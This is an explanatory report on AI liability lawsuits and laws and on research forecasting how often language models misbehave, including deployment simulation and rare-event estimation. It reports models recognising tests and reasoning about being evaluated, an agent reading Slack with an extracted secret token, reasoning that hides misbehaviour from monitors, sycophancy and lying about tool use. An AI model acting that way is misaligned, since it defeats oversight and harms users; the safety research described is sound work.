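A compensation fund can pay people without establishing who caused the harm. The United States taxes each vaccine dose at 75 cents for every disease it prevents, and uses the money to pay people who develop certain listed conditions soon after vaccination. They don't have to prove that the vaccine was responsible. An AI fund could work in a similar way, but if every developer paid the same levy, it would not reward those who took more care. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, treats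 deterrence, quick relief for victims and governance through markets as distinct approaches, and thinks the main task is deciding how to combine them.

### The suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was harmful, especially to children. They say ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also say OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent, and they cite its models' sycophancy as evidence that it manipulated users to keep them engaged. Florida had brought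 a similar suit in June.

The states rely largely on consumer protection law, which lets them show that OpenAI deceived consumers without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. They want court orders to change how ChatGPT works, as well as civil penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Seeking damages for particular injuries could still require them to prove that ChatGPT caused those injuries.

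OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Levy (2026) also reports OpenAI's figures showing that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and mostly use it for learning, information and skills. These figures are compatible with the states' allegations, because a few teenagers could spend hours a day in harmful conversations without raising the average much. Levy also describes a precedent that may encourage the states. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and new safety measures after nearly every state brought claims over harm to children on its platforms.

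Texas followed on 23 October. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation and wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. If a court counted each misled user as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would grow with the number of users, as aggregate harm does. In November California sued over cybersecurity incidents, alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) highlights the theory of public nuisance, which concerns harm to the public at large.

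Private claimants face the harder task of proving what happened to them. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes seven suits in November 2025 alleging that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Four more reached a San Francisco court on the same day as the eight states' suits. Section 230, the US law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, has become a smaller obstacle to such claims, as courts have rejected attempts to defend chatbots under it (TNW, 2026).

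### New rules in Europe and Congress

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. Someone injured by a defective AI system won't have to prove that its maker was careless. The injury can be psychological if doctors recognise it as a medical condition. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both once the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

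The directive leaves out much of the harm that matters in welfare and hiring. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so an applicant whom a hiring program wrongly rejects can't claim under it. Companies also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may limit this defence. The defence weakens the incentive to look for faults nobody has yet foreseen, and that incentive is the main attraction of liability.

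The EU also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring fault-based claims, but the Commission withdrew it. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Liability Directive* had criticised the proposal for basing liability on fault, because claimants would struggle to obtain evidence about general-purpose systems. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the remaining gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for legislation.

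In the United States, two Democrats and a Republican have proposed the draft SAFE AI Act, outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would help a business if an AI agent working for someone else damaged its computers, but a user harmed in conversation with a chatbot would probably need some other law. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Congress has not passed either proposal.

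### Irreversible harm and useful services

Liability comes too late for some people. The Robodebt inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, and no settlement can repair that. Supporters of liability reply that the prospect of paying should make institutions careful beforehand, but Robodebt shows that this can fail when decision-makers don't expect to pay.

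A company feels the cost more directly, but it can't pay more than it has. If a release has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion. But a company worth $5 billion expects to lose only $50 million, because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest. Compulsory insurance could cover some of the difference. Courts can also step in before further harm occurs. Texas has asked for an order under which a court-appointed expert would have to approve OpenAI's new models before release.

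Critics also worry that liability will drive useful services away. *The Wrong Fix*, in which the campaign group Alliance for the Future attacks a New York AI safety bill, compares liability for the misuse of a model to making carmakers pay whenever a criminal misuses a car. The comparison is persuasive for deliberate misuse by strangers but less so for faults in ordinary use, since carmakers do pay for defective brakes.

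The Institute for Law & AI answers that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. But developers can't always charge for the good they do. Consider a hypothetical free chatbot that prevents 200 suicides a year and causes 50. If its developer has to pay for the 50 deaths and earns nothing for preventing the 200, the developer may close the service, and 150 more people a year will die. The developer might instead stop the chatbot from discussing suicide at all, which could protect the developer from lawsuits but leave desperate users with no reply.

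A court could reduce this risk by comparing the chatbot with a safer version the developer could reasonably have built. If an affordable change would have cut the 50 deaths to 20 and still prevented the other 200, the developer should pay for failing to make it. To meet that standard, the developer needs to estimate before release how often each version will give a dangerous answer.

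## Forecasting how often a model will misbehave

Ordinary safety tests are useful for finding out whether a new model can give dangerous answers, but not how often it will give them to real users. To estimate that rate, OpenAI has started replaying old conversations through unreleased models.

### Why test scores are not rates

Testers choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble. One of OpenAI's main test sets consists of real conversations in which its earlier models misbehaved, so error rates on that set are usually much higher than in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives both rates for GPT-5.4. The model produced disallowed content in response to 21% of the hard prompts about harassment, about 330 times the rate in ordinary use, where about 63 of every 100,000 replies contained harassment. For sexual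 content, the hard-prompt rate was only about 60 times the real one, so a developer can't estimate real rates by dividing its test scores by a fixed number. For non-violent crime, the model failed none of the hard prompts but gave disallowed help in about 11 of every 100,000 real replies.

Test sets also cover only the faults someone thought to test for, which is how OpenAI came to release a sycophantic model in April 2025.

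Another problem is that models often recognise tests. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For every kind of standard test, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

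A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. In 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from tests of whether it would scheme or cheat, the model explicitly reasoned that someone was evaluating its alignment, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the developer will underestimate how often it misbehaves. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, faced this problem when testing a later model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's reasoning mentioned evaluation in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

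### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, call their alternative deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
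4. Write instructions that tell another model, the grader, how to recognise each fault, and then stop changing them. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose the grader flags 24 of 200,000 replies for encouraging emotional dependence. The forecast is 12 per 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 18 that accounts only for sampling error. If the new model writes a billion replies a day, the developer should expect about 120,000 such replies among them.

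Because the conversations are a random sample, they are about as difficult as ordinary use and include requests no tester would have invented. They are also realistic enough that the model seldom classifies them as tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 did so for 5.1% of the simulated conversations, almost the same share as for real ones.

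The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. These were the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 faults. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, help with self-harm, and replies that reinforce delusions, and the rest were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search or claiming to have finished a task. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight, but finalized those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

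### How good the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a fault will become more or less common. Among kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. A baseline that compared the models' scores on hard prompts got 7 of 13. Three of the baseline's six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed any hard prompt, so the scores couldn't predict a change. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 of 10 right and the baseline got 7. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* summarised the finding as 92% accuracy in predicting error trends, a figure that holds only for the large changes. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the baseline in 16.

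The simulation also forecasts the rate itself. Its median error was a factor of 1.5, so if a fault occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast might be 6.7 or 15. Forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some faults were hundreds of times more common than others, so anyone who knew roughly which ones were common would also have achieved a high correlation.

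A tougher rival is the assumption that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The researchers scored both methods on GPT-5.4 with

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*

where *p* is the forecast rate and *K* is the number of replies flagged out of *N*. A lower score means that the outcome was less surprising given the forecast. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 faults but slightly worse on average, so the study gives no evidence that it beats assuming no change (*p* = 0.66). Some of the individual results, per 100,000 replies, were as follows.

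| Fault | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

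Lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. It was 21 times as common as predicted. Calculator hacking is fairly harmless, but emotional reliance may not be. The simulation predicted that emotional reliance would become slightly less common, but it became two and a half times as common. At a billion replies a day, OpenAI would have expected 106,000 replies with this problem and got 321,000.

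The average score gives most weight to common faults. Leaving out just one fault, fabricated facts, would have given the simulation the better average score. Williams and colleagues also point out that the simulation beat the no-change assumption on 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times. I would not rely much on this, because a developer learns which faults those are only after release, and selecting faults whose rates changed guarantees that the no-change assumption will do badly.

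The researchers registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on 20 April, and first looked at the real rates on 21 April. Nobody could have adjusted the forecasts to fit the outcomes, but OpenAI didn't have the April forecasts when it decided to release the model. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either the no-change assumption (*p* = 0.64) or estimates based on hard prompts (*p* = 0.13).

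The April forecasts at first beat the hard-prompt estimates convincingly (*p* = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found mistakes in the figures for both the hard-prompt estimates and the forecast of no change. Correcting these raised the *p*-value to 0.047 for the comparison with hard-prompt estimates, and from 0.20 to 0.66 for the comparison with the no-change forecast. The researchers published the corrections even though they made their own method look worse, and they no longer treat the result against hard prompts as confirmation of their hypothesis.

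There is less evidence that the audit can find new faults. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before release. But it was the only significant new form of misaligned behaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT over this period, and it was relatively common. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new type. Assuming the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times, the researchers infer that no new type occurred at a rate above roughly 3 per 100,000.

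### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works (environment error), or because people ask the new model for different things (prompt-shift error). To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. The ratio of the real rate to the forecast is then a product of two parts:

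real ÷ forecast = (real ÷ replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations ÷ replay of old conversations)

The difference between the real rate and the rate when new conversations are replayed is the environment error, since the model and the conversations are the same and only the surroundings differ. The prompt-shift error is the difference between the replay rate and the forecast. If the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the replay gives 15, and the real rate is 30, then prompt shift accounts for a factor of 1.5 and the environment for a factor of 2. The two errors can also partly cancel, if one raises the rate and the other lowers it.

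Most of the large errors came from an imperfect copy of the environment. With a perfect copy, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 rather than 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed.

That is encouraging, because engineers can improve a copy of ChatGPT more easily than they can predict what its users will want next year. But prompt shift may have been small here because the releases came a few months apart and people used them in similar ways. A model with major new abilities would attract new kinds of requests. Rates also change while a model is in use. For the typical fault, they varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models, though OpenAI was also adjusting its system prompts during that time. The researchers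 now think the most recent conversations probably give the best forecasts.

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. An agent may take hundreds of actions on files and websites that have since changed, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the responses from the files and websites. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, showing a judge model one real and one simulated continuation and asking which was real. When the second model had little information, the judge chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. When it also had the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past responses and read-only network access, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

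### What outsiders can do with public chats

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private conversations, so an outside auditor can't repeat the study. The nearest public substitute is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who let researchers publish their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better, compared with 50% for guessing.

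Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. When given WildChat messages, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at close to the real rate, even though people had written those messages long before the fault existed. Individual forecasts can still be far off, as 95% of them fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six faults most closely related to agents as for the others, which is unsurprising because about two-thirds of the sampled chats had no more than two user messages.

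Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0, but made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse, since that uncertainty is hard to detect without seeing the reasoning.

The main advantage of public chats is that anyone can use the same ones to test every company's models. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 10,000 WildChat prompts and 15 models from four developers, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether anything in each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that a judge made by OpenAI may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also made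 by OpenAI.

An auditor could use such a ranking to advise a hospital or regulator which of several chatbots to examine first. To forecast misbehaviour before release, the auditor would still need the developer to provide the model, and only the developer could check the forecast against real use afterwards. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that companies collect newer public conversations, with users' consent, and publish how well those conversations predict rates of misbehaviour in private ones.

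### Use in later releases

OpenAI now includes simulated forecasts in some of its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), it replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall. It expected disallowed sexual content to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses on mental health to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm for each category, so about one in ten unchanged categories would still seem to have changed. It decided that the increase in sexual content did not materially change the model's risk.

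The simulation had improved, with a median environment error of only a factor of 1.2 when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations. But OpenAI had changed its method so much that it couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5. A developer that keeps improving its method may never learn how accurate its published forecasts were unless it also keeps the old version running long enough to check them.

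For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for actions this serious or worse, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. OpenAI treats these results as a sign of internal risk rather than a direct measure of safety among the public.

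The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, so realistic conversations no longer fully prevent models from recognising tests. OpenAI replies that the original sessions came from a mixture of models, and that when it excluded tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Second, the monitor relied on the models' reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write anything incriminating there. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be due to the monitor missing misbehaviour.

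### From bad replies to harmed people

OpenAI's 2025 figures on distressed users did not include the rate of bad answers in ordinary use. Deployment simulation estimates a similar rate, but as a share of all replies rather than of replies to people in distress. But the actual rate of reinforcing delusions, 5.2 per 100,000, doesn't measure how many of the users who received those replies had delusions, believed what they read, or became worse off.

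The grader can also make a forecast look better than it is. The same grader measures the rate before and after release, so if it misses half of all bad replies, both rates will be half their true values and the forecast will still seem accurate. The grader also judges only the last reply, and an older model wrote the earlier replies in the conversation, so the forecast can miss harm that builds up gradually. Simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the researchers' estimates, but they describe those experiments as preliminary.

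The sample is also limited to users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and it excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, and everything that other companies run on OpenAI's models. A forecast for ChatGPT is therefore of little use for predicting how a hospital's or employer's service built on the same model will behave. The hospital could replay its own past conversations with a new version before switching to it, though it would have far fewer conversations than OpenAI.

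Testing with fewer conversations is more likely to miss rare faults. Even OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs at that rate has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 200,000 messages, but it would occur 5,000 times in a day with a billion messages. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, so a developer would have to extrapolate to estimate its rate.

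## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A test that finds no failures still puts an upper limit on how often the model is likely to fail. If the model fails in a share *p* of uses, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, an approximation called the rule of three. After 1,000 trials with no failures, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, or 3 million failures in a billion uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, a developer would need 3 million trials without a failure.

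*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators require this rule when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect, but warns that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The limit is the same whether a model never fails or can fail but happened not to during the test. The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked before accepting a report of zero events. If a grader catches only half of a chatbot's failures, the limit doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

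To do better without running millions of trials, a developer needs to know how close the model came to failing.

### Measuring near misses

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get many refusals and then a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on a prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model produces a specified bad output when it answers the prompt once. Two prompts may both pass a test even if their elicitation probabilities are one in 20 and one in a billion.

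Such hidden differences are common. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models with published weights. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it chose the most likely word at every step. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, forecast three quantities for a deployment of *n* queries. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among them. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one bad output if the model answers each query once, or

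1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

The table compares two hypothetical models that each receive 100,000 queries. For model A, one query has a 60% chance of producing a bad output and each of the others has a one-in-a-million chance. For model B, every query has a one-in-100,000 chance.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 60% | 0.001% |
| Behaviour frequency above 50% | 1 in 100,000 | 0 |
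| Aggregate risk | 64% | 63% |
| Expected number of bad outputs | 0.7 | 1 |

The developer of model A can look for the dangerous prompt and block it, but blocking any one prompt would make almost no difference to model B. Aggregate risk is most useful for catastrophic failures, where even one is too many. For ordinary failures in a system with a billion uses, aggregate risk will usually be close to 100%, so the expected number of failures is a better guide to aggregate harm.

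### Extending the line

To forecast the worst-query risk, Jones and colleagues take the following steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every query in a test set.
2. Convert each one to a score, −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores and work out what share of queries score at least that high. In a test of 1,000 queries, this is about 1 in 1,000 for the top score, 2 in 1,000 for the next, and so on.
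4. Plot the logarithm of that share against the score and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to rarer queries than the test contained.

Jones and colleagues expect a straight line because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three patterns. In one, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share above a given value falls almost linearly in the tail. They justify expecting this pattern in particular partly by analogy with how models improve during training, so the main evidence for the method is their experiments.

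The forecast follows from the equation of the line. Let *S*(*ψ*) be the survival probability, the share of queries that score above *ψ*. In the tail, log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*, where *a* is negative. If *Q* is the score that one query in *n* exceeds, then *S*(*Q*) = 1/*n*, and so

log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*

−log *n* = *aQ* + *b*

*Q* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

The forecast probability is then exp(−exp(−*Q*)). Jones and colleagues print the formula for *Q* with log *n* − *b* instead of log *n* + *b*, which appears to be a misprint. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the version derived here.

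As a simplified example, suppose the top score is −1.5 among 100 queries and −1.0 among 1,000. The line through these two points has *a* ≈ −4.61 and *b* ≈ −11.51, so each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.5 to the top score.

| Queries | Top score | Worst query's probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Test |
| 10,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |
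| 100,000 | 0 | 37% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 55% | Forecast |

No query in the test produced the bad output more than about one time in 15, but the developer should expect at least one of a million queries to produce it more than half the time. With the sign as printed, the formula would give 97% for 100 queries, but the test found 1.1%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on misuse. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics, made forecasts from small samples, and compared the forecasts with the results for much larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried.

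They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries, not just the most dangerous ones. The errors below are their reported averages, converted from a logarithmic scale to factors.

| Quantity | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | about 47 times | about 235 times |
| Behaviour frequency | about 6 times | about 4,500 times |
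| Aggregate risk | about 19 times | about 330 times |

An average error of 47 times is less serious than it sounds because many of the probabilities were extremely small, and at that scale a modest error in the score changes the probability by a huge factor. Raising the score from −0.5 to 0 increases the probability from 19% to 37%, while raising it from −3 to −2.5 increases it from about 2 in a billion to 5 in a million.

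Underestimating a risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, because the developer may then release a model that should have been held back. The extreme-value method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the extreme-value method tends somewhat to overestimate the risk.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. But a model could convey the same information in many other ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each query at least 100 times. They searched the answers for a keyword that indicated useful content. In some cases, no test query succeeded more than half the time, but a query in the larger sample did. The method predicted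 this 75% of the time.

They also forecast whether a model would choose a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. They varied the system prompt to describe different kinds of assistant. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives an average error of 0.05 for the worst-query probability, against 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage largely disappeared when the researchers combined answers to ten questions. A model's multiple-choice answers also may not match what it does when it is free to act.

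### Estimating the chance of a rare answer

The method needs elicitation probabilities, and measuring them by repeating the same prompt takes many attempts. If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts on average, there is a 95% chance that 500 attempts will produce none.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more readily, collect *k* answers from it, and correct for the alteration:

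estimate = (1/*k*) × the sum, over harmful answers, of (probability under the real model ÷ probability under the unsafe version)

Suppose half of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely under the real model. The real model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 250 × (1/5,000) ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. In the experiments, this method matched the estimates from plain repetition while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, with the largest reduction in answers where the fault was rarest.

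They then had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording. A developer who tests one wording of each dangerous request may therefore learn little about what will happen when thousands of people ask in their own words.

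Without fitting a line, Angell and colleagues also used these estimates to predict the worst-query risk among new requests. If a share *F* of test queries have elicitation probabilities at or below a threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds it is 1 − *F*^*n*. If one test query in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, the chance for 2,000 new queries is 86%. The predictions were accurate when the researchers used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the risk for the other 70%. This test was fairly easy because a random split puts rewordings of almost every request in both groups. The formula also gives a risk of zero for any *n* when no test query exceeds the threshold, so it can't replace the extreme-value forecast for failures that the test missed.

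In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (ICML 2026) borrow a technique that physicists use to study rare events in molecules. They take one of the model's answers, cut it at a random point, and let the model write a new ending. They repeat this many times, tending to keep endings that bring the answer closer to the rare behaviour, and then correct the results for that preference.

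The researchers tested the new technique on a tiny model trained to write children's stories, using very hard-to-read text as a stand-in for failure. Ordinary sampling produced 4.2 million stories but few or none of the most unreadable kind. With about the same amount of computation, the new technique estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than sampling could, with a margin of error for each. Some of the smallest estimates changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled the length of the run, so they are probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

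The technique works best when researchers can measure how close an answer is to failure. Readability changes gradually from one story to the next, whereas two refusals to help a criminal may look equally safe. Dorman and colleagues acknowledge that in cases like the refusals, researchers would need a smoother measure that correlates with the harm. They suggest using their technique to make accurate estimates for a few prompts and Jones and colleagues' method to extrapolate to many.

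Dorman's technique can work with only the model's answers, but Angell's requires the model's weights, which an outside auditor of a commercial chatbot usually doesn't have. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) also avoids building an unsafe version of the model. It periodically shifts effort toward partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the failure, and the paper reports more reliable estimates than plain repetition on both small and large models.

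All of these sampling methods need to find at least some failures. In 2024, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested an alternative that fits a distribution to a model's internal activity and extrapolates from it. In tests on very small models, with outputs that occurred between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, this worked better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. ARC still considers the approach promising for failures so hard to trigger that a search may never find one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule for comparing such methods fairly, since auditors miss real failures when estimates are too low and waste time when they are too high.

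### When the line is wrong

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. This holds in their tests because they drew both groups from the same set of model-written queries. A chatbot's developer could take test queries from past conversations instead, but those conversations may still lack the few prompts that matter most.

Suppose one real prompt in 10,000 belongs to an unusually dangerous kind. If that share is *ε*, the chance that a test of *m* prompts contains none of them and a deployment of *n* prompts contains at least one is

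(1 − *ε*)^*m* × [1 − (1 − *ε*)^*n*]

For a test of 1,000 and a deployment of 100,000, this is about 90%. The ten highest test scores would then all come from ordinary prompts, so the line through them would contain no information about the dangerous kind. Anthropic compares the method to predicting how cold a lake is further down from the pattern of temperatures at shallow depths. The comparison also shows the method's weakness, because some lakes turn sharply colder below a certain depth.

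Schwarzer and Niekum found large forecasting errors with real prompts. They took conversations that the WildChat collection marks as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the typical forecast was too low for all 11 models, by a factor of between 5 and 246 at the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst. Forty-four prompts is a very small test, and an offensive first word is a mild failure. But more prompts may not solve the problem. In a related experiment with one small model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000. The direction of the error depends on whether the tail of the scores curves up or down beyond the range tested, which can't be determined from the test.

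Forecasts can still be wrong when the test prompts resemble real ones on average. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures but differ by any amount in their most extreme scores.

The forecast treats each query as a separate draw, but users also adapt, and someone who finds a prompt that works can post it online. A prompt that gets a bad answer 19% of the time might normally turn up once in 10,000 queries, but if people submit it a million times, it will produce about 190,000 bad answers. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't learn from their attempts.

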